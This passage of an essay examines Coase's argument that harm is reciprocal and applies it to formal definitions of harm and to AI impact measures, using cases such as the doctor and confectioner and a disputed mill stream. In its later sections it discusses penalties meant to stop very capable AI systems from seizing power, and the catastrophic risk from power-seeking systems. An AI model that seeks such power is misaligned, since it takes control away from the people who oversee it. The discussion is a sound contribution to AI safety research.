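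Simpson meant this as a criticism, but it supports Coase's claim that harm is reciprocal. If leaving people alone always favours one of them, then inaction isn't a neutral baseline for judging who disturbed whom.

Coase replied the same year, in *Law and Economics and A. W. Brian Simpson* (1996). Campbell and Klaes report in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (2016) that he mostly separated the work of economists from that of lawyers and declined to defend the specific positions of his 1960 article. He also complained that Simpson had misunderstood his theory. Campbell and Klaes think Simpson won the argument about legal history. The judge who first heard *Sturges* called it a clear case for the doctor and said nobody really disputed that the noise was a nuisance. He didn't treat medicine and confectionery as competing uses with equal claims.

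But Campbell and Klaes also ask why the nuisance seemed so obvious, since students new to the case tend to think that the doctor caused the trouble by building his consulting room. Their answer is that English law prohibits only unreasonable interference with a neighbour's land, and judges decide what is reasonable partly by what they expect the district to become. In *Hole v Barlow* (1858), a court had warned that the manufacturing towns would be full of lawsuits if everyone made uncomfortable by an offensive trade could sue. Wimpole Street seemed likely to be used for professional practices and homes, so the pounding there was a nuisance.

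Simpson himself conceded that judges expect neighbours to tolerate one another to some degree, and that "to this weak extent" they accept reciprocity. Campbell and Klaes say this in effect agrees with Coase, because the cases that matter are those at the margin. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* is closer to Simpson's position. It holds that nuisance law deals only with harms that also violate rights, not with the wider class of costs. But it describes neighbours' rights as equal and conflicting, so a judge would still have to reconcile those rights before knowing which losses count as harms.

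### Invasions and the right to exclude

Other critics agree that the direction of harm comes from a decision about rights, but they think society made that decision long ago and should usually keep to it. Smith (2009), in *Law and Economics*, says that a consistent follower of Coase would have to ask whether fists or noses cause punches. He accepts that refusing to name a cause is useful in theory, but argues that in practice "causation is unidirectional", because people have settled in advance what counts as an invasion. He thinks they should keep to those decisions unless there is a good reason not to, and admits that there sometimes is. He cites *Jacque v Steenberg Homes* (1997), in which a Wisconsin court refused to consider how much damage a trespass had done, or whether the landowners had been reasonable to refuse entry.

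Smith gives moral reasons for this as well as practical ones, but his main practical reason is that information takes effort to gather and use. Merrill and Smith (2001), in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?*, contrast a contract, which binds a few known people, with property, which binds everybody. Someone walking through a car park knows not to take any of the cars. She doesn't need to know who owns them, whether they are leased or what the owners plan to do with them. The duty to leave a car alone is "broadcast to the world from the thing itself". Coase had described ownership as a list of things the owner may do. If ownership were only that, passers-by would need to consult a different list for every car. Merrill and Smith think this problem was easy to overlook because Coase considered disputes between just two parties.

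Merrill and Smith later applied Coase's own method to property. Their *Making Coasean Property More Coasean* (2011) proposes a "Coase corollary", which holds that if transactions cost nothing, including the cost of finding things out, total wealth would be the same under any system of property. Because transactions do have costs, it is cheaper to begin with a simple right to exclude others from a thing, which lets the owner choose among its uses without a court or official having to list them all.

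This is a good argument for a crude baseline. A robot that goes round the vase follows much the same rule as the woman in the car park, since it leaves the thing as it was without asking whose it is. Smith's argument also shows why such a rule could be sensible even though it sometimes protects rubbish. But it is an argument for an allocation of rights. Smith rejects reciprocity as a way of deciding everyday cases but agrees with Coase that the direction of harm depends on a prior decision about who may exclude whom. They disagree mostly about how often anyone should reopen that decision.

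Saving information also doesn't determine which simple rule to adopt. "No noise may pass through a party wall" and "people may make any noise they like on their own premises" are both short and easy to learn, but the doctor would have chosen the first and the confectioner the second. The argument supports clear boundaries, but deciding where to put them requires some other reason.

Schroeder and Carlson (2025), in *Property and Information*, question the history that this account implies. As they read Smith, people could in principle have managed with contracts alone, and adopted property because it was cheaper. They object that bargaining cannot be an alternative to property because it presupposes property, as Coase understood. They also think that the cost of telling the world about a claim is mostly sunk. Once an owner has acquired land, she keeps her right to exclude people without announcing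 it again. In their view, property gives owners power as well as giving everyone else information. That power matters to the tenant with the pram, who wants the robot to leave it where it is and cares little about how few facts the robot needed.

The case for simple rules may also weaken as information becomes easier to get. A passer-by can't look up who owns every object she sees, but a building's robot might have a register of who owns what and who has permission to use the corridor. It could then follow more detailed rules than "leave everything alone". But the tenants would still have to predict what the robot would do, so a simple rule would keep much of its value for them.

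### First come, first protected

Some libertarians think they can identify the aggressor without relying on custom. Block, in *Private Property Rights, Economic Freedom, and Professor Coase*, discusses an example from the economist David Friedman. People build houses in former wheat fields under an airport's flight path and then can't sleep. Friedman had said it was not entirely clear whether the victim was the householder or the airline, which a court might force to install expensive noise controls. Block replies that it is very clear, because whoever arrived second is the invader.

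Block's rule comes from John Locke, who held that people acquire unowned land by being the first to work it. Block extends this to pollution and noise. Suppose a chemical plant occupies one acre and its fumes spread over the surrounding square mile. If a homeowner was there first, the plant is trespassing, and a court should stop it and award damages. If the plant was there first, it has acquired both its acre and a right to pollute the whole square mile, so a homeowner who moves in later deserves nothing.

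Block has a serious argument against letting a judge decide by weighing costs. He says the cost of a choice is whatever the person gives up by making it, and outsiders cannot observe or compare what that is worth to each party. In a real dispute, figures like Coase's for smoke damage and avoidance would be hard to obtain, while the date a plant opened would be much easier to establish.

But in Block's two stories the same fumes reach the same house, and only the dates differ. The plant changes from aggressor to victim because of his rule about first arrivals. Applied to *Sturges*, the rule would presumably reverse the result in Bridgman's favour. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as a first use, and it isn't obvious that letting fumes drift across empty land counts as working that land.

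This needn't embarrass libertarians. Murray Rothbard, whose account of property and pollution Block cites, wrote in an essay republished by Mises Daily that a ban on interfering with A's property implies that A's title is just. He concluded that such bans are far from value-free, and he was content with that because he had a theory of just titles. A designer who adopts the starting-state baseline because the vase was there before the robot relies on part of that theory, probably without having considered the rest.

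### Injuries to the body

Recent defenders of Coase still make his claim in very general terms. Miceli (2024), in *Reciprocal Causation*, explains reciprocal harm as meaning that the arrow of causation has no definitive direction. Guerra-Pujol (2023), in *Coase's Parable*, writes that when one party accuses another of harm, both are "almost always" responsible. Guerra-Pujol (December 2025), in *Coase's Fable*, goes further by calling reciprocal harm an axiom or truism, which he traces to Coase's student years at the London School of Economics, but he is also more cautious, exploring the idea's outer limits.

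The claim that harm is reciprocal can be a truism and still have limits, perhaps because being necessary for a harm is different from being responsible for it. It always takes two parties to make a conflict. But when a burglar hits a sleeping man, the man was necessary for the injury and not responsible for any of it. If Guerra-Pujol is looking for cases in which reciprocity fails, injuries like this are the obvious place to start.

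Damage to things is a less clear case. In *St Helen's Smelting Co v Tipping* (1865), where fumes from a copper works had killed or injured a landowner's trees, the House of Lords distinguished material injury to property from mere discomfort. Later courts have repeatedly observed the distinction. On the usual reading, the character of the district matters when courts judge discomfort, but not when they judge visible damage. Campbell and Klaes call this distinction unsustainable and say it effectively condoned general industrial pollution. Even where it works, it relies on the complainant owning the trees.

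A broken nose is bad for the person who has it under any system of law, or under none, and if A's fist broke B's nose, the injury went from A to B. Stopping A would have kept him from doing something he wanted to do, but it would not have injured him. We can describe this difference without mentioning rights. Coase's statement that sparing B would harm A is therefore least convincing in this case, where Epstein's pattern is strongest.

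Even the argument from bodily injury relies partly on entitlements. Merrill and Smith place bodily integrity alongside property among the rights that bind everyone, and Block begins from the idea that people own themselves. Surgeons cut people, boxers hit them, and a householder may knock down an intruder. In each case the injury has the same physical direction as in an assault, but consent or self-defence changes who, if anyone, did wrong. Bodily injury therefore has a direction before anyone assigns rights, but judging that one person wronged another requires a rule about what people may do to each other, and the rule against unprovoked violence is so widely shared that people rarely notice they are relying on it.

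The LPE Project's *Is Climate Change an Externality* discusses the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni's reading of Coase, on which a smokestack can harm people's health only if they choose to live near it. Battistoni thinks Coase was right that Pigou made a moral judgment when he treated pollution as bad but applied no such standards to other goods. The smoke clearly damages the lungs of residents who share the air, but that alone doesn't settle whether the factory should close or pay for them to move.

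People are more evenly divided over infection. Someone with a mild illness who goes shopping may fatally infect a customer with a weak immune system. A rule that keeps the ill person at home protects the customer, who might otherwise have to stay at home instead. Only the ill person can physically injure the other, but either may lose the freedom to go out.

A robot arm that crushes a tenant's hand has injured the tenant, whatever the lease's terms for the corridor. Few people would object if the designer wrote this into the deviation measure, but she would have to add it herself. Relative reachability averages over possible states of the world and gives states with an uninjured hand no more weight than states with an intact vase.

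## Mathematical definitions of harm and the default each one needs

A designer who wants a crushed hand to count for more than a broken vase needs a definition of harm that a computer can apply. Several groups have written such definitions since 2022, mostly starting from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The definition doesn't depend on rights, so a burglar who takes a man's silver and a rival shop that takes his customers both harm him.

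### Otherwise than what?

"Without it" leaves open what would have happened instead. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a philosophers' example in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both. The spray left Batman better off than he would otherwise have been, but worse off than if the Joker had left him alone, which the Joker could also have done. Most people would compare the spray with leaving Batman alone, presumably because they think the Joker had no right to spray anyone. They might disagree more about a developer who drops a plan for a ten-storey block and builds five storeys instead. The neighbour gets more light than the old plan would have left her, but less than she had before the block was built.

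In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the kind of harm that could justify a criminal law is a wrongful setback to someone's interests. The victim must lose something he has a stake in, through conduct that violates his rights. By this definition, the burglar harms the man and the rival shop doesn't, even if the shop costs him more. The definition refers to rights explicitly, so nobody can apply it without first knowing who has a right to what. The mathematical definitions leave out the word "wrongful" and need a default instead, and the choice of default matters a lot.

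### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They use a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on others, so that one can work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For a list of possible outcomes, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

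Here a is the action the agent took, x is the circumstances, y is the outcome, and U is how good the result is for the person affected. The default action is ā, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced. For each outcome y* that the default might have led to, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been and weights it by how likely that outcome was, given what actually happened. The "max" leaves out cases where the person did better than under the default. A matching formula counts those as benefits.

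The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent recovery rate, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. With no treatment as the default, the formula matches this preference. Anyone who dies on Treatment 1 would have died without it, so it harms nobody. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients.

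The same model can be run with other defaults. The first row below holds the figures that Richens and colleagues chose to compare, and the other rows follow from their assumptions about how patients respond:

| Default action | Harm from no treatment | Harm from Treatment 1 | Harm from Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

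If each treatment serves as the default for the other, they are equally harmful. Treatment 1 looks safer only in comparison with doing nothing.

Richens and colleagues design an agent to avoid harm by having it maximise utility minus weighted harm, U − λh. This formula has the same form as the penalty formula for impact measures, with the default action in place of the baseline. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected gain in utility over the default. The default therefore affects the agent's choices only when λ is above zero, which makes harms weigh more than benefits.

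They offer no general method for choosing the default and leave it to the practitioner, much as a researcher has to choose the control group for a trial. In their examples, the default depends on whether the person has a duty to treat the patient. If a doctor's guidelines require Treatment 1 but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies, they take Treatment 1 as the default, so the doctor has harmed the patient. If a passing bystander with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies, the default is no treatment, so the bystander has only failed to help.

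Some defaults don't come from duties. In another of their examples, a doctor follows the guidelines, gives Treatment 2 and sets off a fatal allergic reaction. They use no treatment as the default here because they are asking what the drug itself did. They also applied the formula to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a zero dose as the default. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the drug's effect. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses an equally natural default for software that advises experts, which is the expert working alone. The software does harm only when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. Hardly anyone would object to these defaults, but none of these cases involves a second person whose claim conflicts with the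 first person's.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues objected that a default action can never count as harmful, because the formula compares it with itself. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction has done no harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues replied that an action is trivially no worse than itself, and that someone who wants to know whether the drug was harmful should choose a different default.

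The alternative that Beckers and colleagues proposed uses a default utility, d, which is a level of welfare. In their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the outcome is worse for her than d.
- H2: for some alternative action, the agent's taking the actual one instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

For what they call strict harm, they add a condition, H3, that the alternative would not in fact have left her even worse off.

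The technical definition of "caused" used here allows some facts to be held fixed while the action changes. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died either way, so under the simple counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball didn't kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

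The default utility matters most when someone fails to confer a benefit. Suppose Batman does not tip his waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues set the default at the waiter's welfare with a tip, so Batman harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, they set it at the waiter's welfare without one. H1 then fails and there is no harm, even though Batman does the same thing and the waiter can lose the same amount.

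They treat golf clubs the same way. Batman considers giving Robin a set but keeps it. This doesn't harm Robin, because nothing suggests that he is "entitled to expect golf clubs". If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a set at the start of every season, the default rises and the same decision harms him. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts on a similar pair of cases by asking whether the giver had an ethical obligation, for example because the other person had already paid for the clubs. In both papers, an entitlement or a duty determines the default in the cases where it matters most.

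Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can bear on the default, give no method for choosing it, and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. They consider this a strength. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia can express their dispute as a disagreement about the default, d. That could help a court, which hears both sides before it decides, but a designer has to choose a number for d before the system runs.

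The modeler also has to decide which alternatives to include. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its owner, Bob. If the car could only swerve or carry on, the swerve harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both crashes. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

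Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extended the definition to amounts. If an action caused outcome o instead of o′, the harm relative to that alternative is:

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

Here u is the person's utility, and the total harm is the largest such value across the alternatives. Suppose the customary tip is $20 and a diner who has only $5 leaves $1. The harm to the waiter corresponds to $4, because he could not have received more than $5. A diner with $30 harms nobody by leaving $20, even though the waiter would have liked the other $10.

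Changing the default d can change which treatment a doctor should choose. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery kills her (utility 0) with probability p and otherwise restores her to full health (utility 1). If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and surgery does an expected p, so surgery is less harmful whenever p is below 0.5. If she has long been used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery does an expected 0.5p, so the medicine is less harmful whenever p is above 0.

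Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default for the two treatments with equal recovery rates, and compare each treatment with every alternative. They find that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, who would have recovered on Treatment 2, and that Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent it kills. They think being left untreated is a bad default because a hospital could then avoid harming anyone by turning everyone away.

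Default utilities also have a problem, which Richens and colleagues illustrate with another story about golf clubs. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, and she keeps them. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility has to be higher than his welfare after it. But then Alice has harmed him too, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Bob has a right not to be robbed by Eve, but no right to Alice's clubs. A default action can reflect this difference because it concerns what a particular agent does. A default utility only sets a level of welfare for Bob, so anyone who could have kept him above it may count as harming him.

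### The noise dispute under each definition

All of these examples have one person whose welfare is in question. In a dispute over land there are at least two. Suppose an AI system manages the building where Coase's doctor and confectioner work, and it controls the confectioner's machinery. With Coase's figures from 1959, running the machinery costs the doctor $200 and stopping it costs the confectioner $100. Each definition then registers the following losses as harm:

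| What the designer supplies | Harm if the machinery runs | Harm if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual account, each choice compared with the other | Doctor, $200 | Confectioner, $100 |
| Feinberg's definition, doctor has a right to quiet | Doctor, $200 | None |
| Feinberg's definition, confectioner has a right to make noise | None | Confectioner, $100 |
| Default action: machinery stopped | Doctor, $200 | None |
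| Default action: machinery running | None | Confectioner, $100 |
| Default utility: each man's welfare when undisturbed | Doctor, $200 | Confectioner, $100 |
| Default utility: doctor undisturbed, confectioner stopped | Doctor, $200 | None |
| Default utility: doctor disturbed, confectioner working | None | Confectioner, $100 |
| Default utility: doctor disturbed, confectioner stopped | None | None |

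The two default actions give the same results as the two rights in Feinberg's definition, but this doesn't show that a default action is a right. The designer may have picked "stopped" because machines are off until someone turns them on, without considering the doctor. But the designer's reason doesn't affect whose loss the system counts.

The effect of the default depends on λ. Suppose the system minimizes the sum of both men's losses plus λ times the harm. With "stopped" as the default, the total is 200 + 200λ if the machinery runs and 100 if it stops, so the system always stops it. With "running" as the default, the total is 200 if the machinery runs and 100 + 100λ if it stops. The system then stops the machinery if λ is below 1 but lets it run if λ is above 1, even though the doctor loses twice as much from the noise as the confectioner would from stopping. Richens and colleagues tried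 λ values of 10 and 100 for their drug doses.

The designer can set both men's default utilities at their undisturbed welfare, without favouring either. Someone then suffers harm whatever the system does. A system that minimises total harm would stop the machinery, because stopping it does $100 of harm and letting it run does $200. Coase's comparison of market values gives the same answer. But treating both men as entitled to be undisturbed is also an assumption about entitlements. It seems fair for two tradesmen but much less so for a householder and a burglar, because the burglar's default would have to include the silver he steals.

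The organ-transplant case in *Quantifying Harm* depends on the same kind of assumption. Five patients will die unless a hospital kidnaps Billy, a healthy passer-by, and takes his organs. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms no one. This conclusion requires counting the patients' current state as dying. If their default were being alive, leaving Billy alone would harm all five. Few people would choose that default, probably because they think Billy has a right to his own organs.

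### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

More recent definitions also need a point of comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of an AI's decision against a baseline decision. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action harms a person if her outcome is worse than it would have been under a second action, and the harm rate is the proportion of people the action harms.

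Rankings can be inconsistent if the default changes with each comparison. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Counting the people harmed can produce a similar cycle. Suppose one patient does best on A, then B, then C, a second does best on B, then C, then A, and a third does best on C, then A, then B. Two of the three do worse on B than on A, two do worse on C than on B, and two do worse on A than on C. A fixed default would prevent the cycle because each treatment would have one score, but the order could then depend on the default. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which requires no counterfactual comparison but also removes the extra protection against harm that Richens and colleagues wanted.

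*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead lets the designer specify which event counts as harmful. A guardrail then estimates how much releasing a prediction would raise the odds of that event, compared with withholding it. This assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and the paper says cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. For systems that act, it says the guardrail needs "a conservative default action or policy". In the noise dispute, the doctor and the confectioner would each propose a different default.

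### Young's impossibility result

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can specify harm completely. The theorem treats the truth about harm as a random variable, O, and the AI's specification of harm as another, I. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about harm. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty goes away once one knows the specification. When H(O) is above zero and harm is external to the specification, the result is:

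I(O; I) < H(O)

So some uncertainty remains, however good the learning algorithm and however much data it has.

The mutual information I(O; I) can never exceed the entropy H(O), but the two can be equal, as when O is a coin toss and I is an accurate record of it. A strict inequality requires the assumption that no specification of harm can be as complete as that record. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) derives the strict inequality from the externality of harm and the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The assumption is plausible, since doctors have tried to define harm for millennia without finishing, but the theorem doesn't prove it, so most of the argument depends on calling harm "external".

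The inequality contains no default and gives no reason to favour the doctor or the confectioner. Suppose residents have a right to quiet in half of all streets, but a specification doesn't record which half. The specification lacks some information about whose loss is a harm, and a list of streets would supply it. A designer can add a missing default of this kind, but Young's theorem is about what would still be missing afterwards.

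Young's plan for measuring the entropy of harm is more relevant to defaults. Young suggests estimating this entropy from how much people disagree about cases such as medical triage and the choices of self-driving cars. Disagreement about who is entitled to quiet would raise the estimate and make it less clear that there is a single truth, O, that the specification could fail to capture.

Because software can't capture harm completely, Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. A limit on force would protect a tenant's hand whatever default the designer chose, but a slow, gentle robot could still block the corridor.

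## Whether an impact measure can be neutral between the parties

A formula that mentions neither party to a dispute can be impartial, in that it treats people in the same position alike, but it may not let its designer stay out of the dispute. Suppose a robot's trolley and a tenant's pram both need a corridor that only one can have. If the two people involved are in the same position, an impartial formula gives the designer no reason to prefer either of them.

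Nobody appears to have applied Coase's argument to impact measures, so this point is an inference from two separate literatures. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) quotes his passage on reciprocal harm, but in a discussion of environmental problems. Among AI researchers, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closest. They borrow the economic result that, when a contract can't cover everything, two partners make the most joint profit if the property rights go to the one whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit more. They add that, in economic terms, allocating property rights is just a way of determining a reward function. The symmetry argument goes in the other direction, from a reward function to the rights it allocates.

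### Swapping the parties

Suppose that A and B both want something that only one of them can use. Write s_A for the outcome in which A's use prevails, and s_B for the outcome in which B's does. Now imagine that the two people change places, each taking over the other's belongings, plans and abilities, and write σ (sigma) for this swap. The argument makes three assumptions:

- Swapping A and B turns s_A into s_B and leaves the rest of the situation as it was.
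- Swapping them leaves the baseline, b, as it was.
- The weights are equal, so a given loss counts the same whether A or B suffers it.

With equal weights, swapping the people in both the state and the baseline can't change the deviation. This gives:

d(s_A, b) = d(σ(s_A), σ(b)) = d(s_B, b)

The two outcomes get the same penalty whatever the value of λ, so in a symmetric situation a measure can rank them only if its baseline or weights favour one of the two people.

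Most baselines favor one party. For example, if A is already using the thing when the system starts and the baseline is the starting state, then the baseline is s_A, the state in which A uses it. A's use therefore has a penalty of zero, and B's use has a positive one. A symmetric baseline might be a world in which nobody uses the thing, or an imaginary one in which both do.

A symmetric baseline gives the same penalty whether A or B gets the thing, but only one of them can have it. The task reward may then determine who does, for instance by favoring A if A is the system's customer, even though the penalty exists to protect outsiders like B. Or the software may choose at random. That seems fair if neither has a better claim, but unfair if B has paid for the thing, and a formula without information about payments would not account for that.

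### The mill and the stream

Real neighbours are never mirror images of each other. Suppose an AI system controls the gate that sends a stream through a mill. When the mill is on, Ben, who works there, can do 6 things, such as grinding wheat or sawing oak, while Ana, who lives downstream, can do only 1. When it is off, Ben can do 1 thing and Ana can do 5, such as fishing and watering her vegetables. The designer might score the two outcomes in any of these ways:

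| What the measure counts | Mill on | Mill off | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only, with "on" as the baseline | Penalty 0 | Penalty 5 | On |
| Losses only, with "off" as the baseline | Penalty 4 | Penalty 0 | Off |
| Losses only, with both people undisturbed as the baseline | Penalty 4 | Penalty 5 | On |
| Total options | 7 options | 6 options | On |
| Total options, with Ana's counted twice | 8 options | 11 options | Off |

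If the mill starts on and is switched off, Ben loses 5 options and Ana gains 4, but a measure that counts only losses excludes Ana's gain. If the mill starts off and is switched on, Ana loses 4 options, and Ben's gain of 5 doesn't count. Each baseline therefore protects whoever already has the water. Turner and colleagues also count gains as deviations for their auxiliary goals. Doing that here would strengthen the protection, because switching the mill on or off would then carry a penalty of 9.

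The designer could instead drop the baseline and add up everyone's options. The mill then stays on, by 7 to 6. If she gives Ana double weight, perhaps because Ana is poorer, the mill goes off, by 11 to 8. The answer changes once Ana's weight passes 1.25. It also depends on which options the designer counts as distinct. If she counts grinding wheat and grinding rye as one option, the unweighted totals tie at 6. If she also merges sawing oak with sawing pine, "off" wins by 6 to 5.

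Researchers still choose baselines of this kind, usually for engineering reasons. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only changes for the worse. Its stated reasons are that the system should not be penalised repeatedly for the effects of one action, or at all for not acting. Both are sensible, but in the mill dispute, a system that is not penalised for leaving the gate alone has a reason to let whoever has the water keep it.

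Relative reachability and Turner's measure count the system's own options rather than Ben's or Ana's. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Turner that a broken vase is the owner's loss, not the robot's. Turner answered that a robot's abilities are much easier to specify than a person's, and that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. The robot's options are a reasonable approximation of a person's when the robot has one owner. But a robot that works in the mill can do more when the mill is on, so its options are a much better guide to Ben's than to Ana's.

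### Differences that anyone could measure

The symmetry argument doesn't apply if the parties differ in a way that matters to the harm. Suppose Ben would lose a week's work if the mill stopped for a week, while running it would kill fruit trees that Ana has grown for thirty years. Swapping the two people would then change the situation. A formula that penalises irreversible losses more heavily would favour Ana without the designer having to choose between them by name.

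This reply assumes that reversibility is a physical fact, which Stuart Armstrong doubted in *Reversible changes* (2019). He imagined a robot whose quickest route runs through a shallow pool, with a bucket of water in the way. Whether the robot can undo the damage of kicking the bucket into the pool depends on what people need or value in the water. If they care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can refill the bucket. If an industrial process needs a particular balance of salts, restoring the water will be difficult. If the water comes from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, nothing will restore it. Armstrong argued that a robot can't simply avoid all irreversible actions, because almost every action is irreversible by some standard and the robot would have to stand still.

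Two readers suggested ways to handle the industrial bucket without asking about anyone's values. One, posting as michaelcohen, thought that for most goals a fresh bucket with the same salts would be as good as the old one, so the penalty should roughly match the cost of replacing the mixture. Another, Donald Hobson, proposed following the consequences further. If the water is going to a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, a physical model can predict the explosion. Both ideas seem workable for salts and reactors, but they don't help the widow, whose bathwater has no market price and no dangerous physical effects.

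Krakovna replied that designers could put extra weight on particular states, and that impact measures don't have to be value-agnostic as long as they need less information about people's preferences than learning all their values would. Armstrong fully agreed. He thought low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree about what counts as low impact.

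Even if everyone agrees about which losses are reversible, giving priority to irreversible ones decides who has to give way. Ana could plant trees that die after one dry week, and Ben would have to stop his mill to save them, much as Bridgman had to stop his mortars for the new consulting room. Many people would accept a rule that protects the more fragile use, but it would matter to Ben when she planted the trees. Categories that look natural can also be arbitrary. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* recounts Coase's observation that the common law treats escaped wild and domestic animals differently and classes the rabbit as wild, though many people would call it tame.

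### Disasters for both parties

An impartial measure can still rank outcomes that affect the parties alike. If the dam bursts and sweeps away both the mill and the garden, Ben and Ana are both worse off than they would be with the mill on or off. A measure with equal weights can therefore rank the burst below both of those outcomes. Someone who wants an impact measure only for preventing disasters may therefore never need it to favor either party.

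Turner has come to think mostly about this use. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) compared the faults of several baselines. In the comments, Turner distinguished two purposes for impact measures. One is to stop very capable AI systems from seizing power, with catastrophic results. The other is to penalise unwanted side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thought a clean solution to the power problem would not need information about cats and pigeons, but a full solution for side effects would, because some effects matter only in light of people's values. Others, such as a broken vase on the far side of the planet, are too distant to affect the system's own options.

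A penalty on gaining power would leave the system free to open or close the gate, unless the mill also supplied the system's electricity. Such a penalty could be neutral between Ben and Ana because it would leave their dispute for someone else to settle. This neutrality is valuable if the alternative is an AI system that takes over the valley. But the system still has to choose each morning whether to open or close the gate.

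It is also uncertain whether researchers can understand power without considering several parties. Koen Holtman, another commenter, thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two power-seekers with different goals share an environment, and wanted models with two or more players. Turner replied that the simplest workable design would just keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

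### How the aim of neutrality changed

Early hopes for a neutral measure rested on an upper bound. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) suggested that "impact on everything" might be far simpler to define than "impact on everything people care about", and could never be smaller. A designer could then limit the second by limiting the first, without knowing what people cared about. In support, he imagined aliens with nonhuman minds working on the same problem, and found it easy to believe that they would arrive at a measure humans would also consider safe.

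He faced the same difficulty as Armstrong and Levinstein, since even a one-gram mass on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon. The thought experiment about aliens is persuasive for large disasters, since they would presumably notice if somebody blew up the Moon. They seem less likely to agree with each other about Ben and Ana, and an upper bound on total change wouldn't help, since the stream has to run somewhere.

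In 2018 Turner explicitly required that an impact measure be objective, or value-neutral. His reason was that people need impact measures in case their attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a measure that depended on the same teaching would probably fail too. That is a strong argument for using as little information about human values as possible. It gives less reason to avoid a simple rule that a designer writes by hand, since such a rule doesn't depend on the teaching.

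Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that a measure could be objective, safe and useful all at once. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at the board game Go, building AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe, and a measure with no information about values would have missed it. A formula that heavily penalises everything except inaction would be objective and safe, but a system using it would never do any work. Turner answered that human goals are not like this, because people who lose to a program at Go can still switch it off. He may be right about Go, but in a dispute over water the problem arises even though Ben and Ana both want ordinary things.

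In July 2020 Turner added a note saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures, but he had not conceded that every measure must contain human values. By then he thought of impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want. He hoped that stopping AI systems from gaining power would protect that ability, even if the systems did not know who people were or what they wanted.

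Lindner and colleagues moved away from neutrality more directly. They argued that existing deviation measures still need some notion of value, because otherwise a system treats good and bad side effects alike. They said Turner's auxiliary goals could express the designer's views about which effects matter, but that how to specify those views remained an open problem.

In May 2021 Krakovna told AXRP that it was "probably not possible" to construct an impact measure that was both value-agnostic and useful, and credited Shah with the point. She also thought it wasn't especially important to try. Human preferences could enter through the way the designer represents the world or through the weights on different options. In the mill example, the designer would decide whether wheat and rye are separate things and how much Ana's options count. Krakovna wasn't sure that this would be easier than learning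 people's values in general, but a separate penalty for impact might make the reward function easier to interpret.

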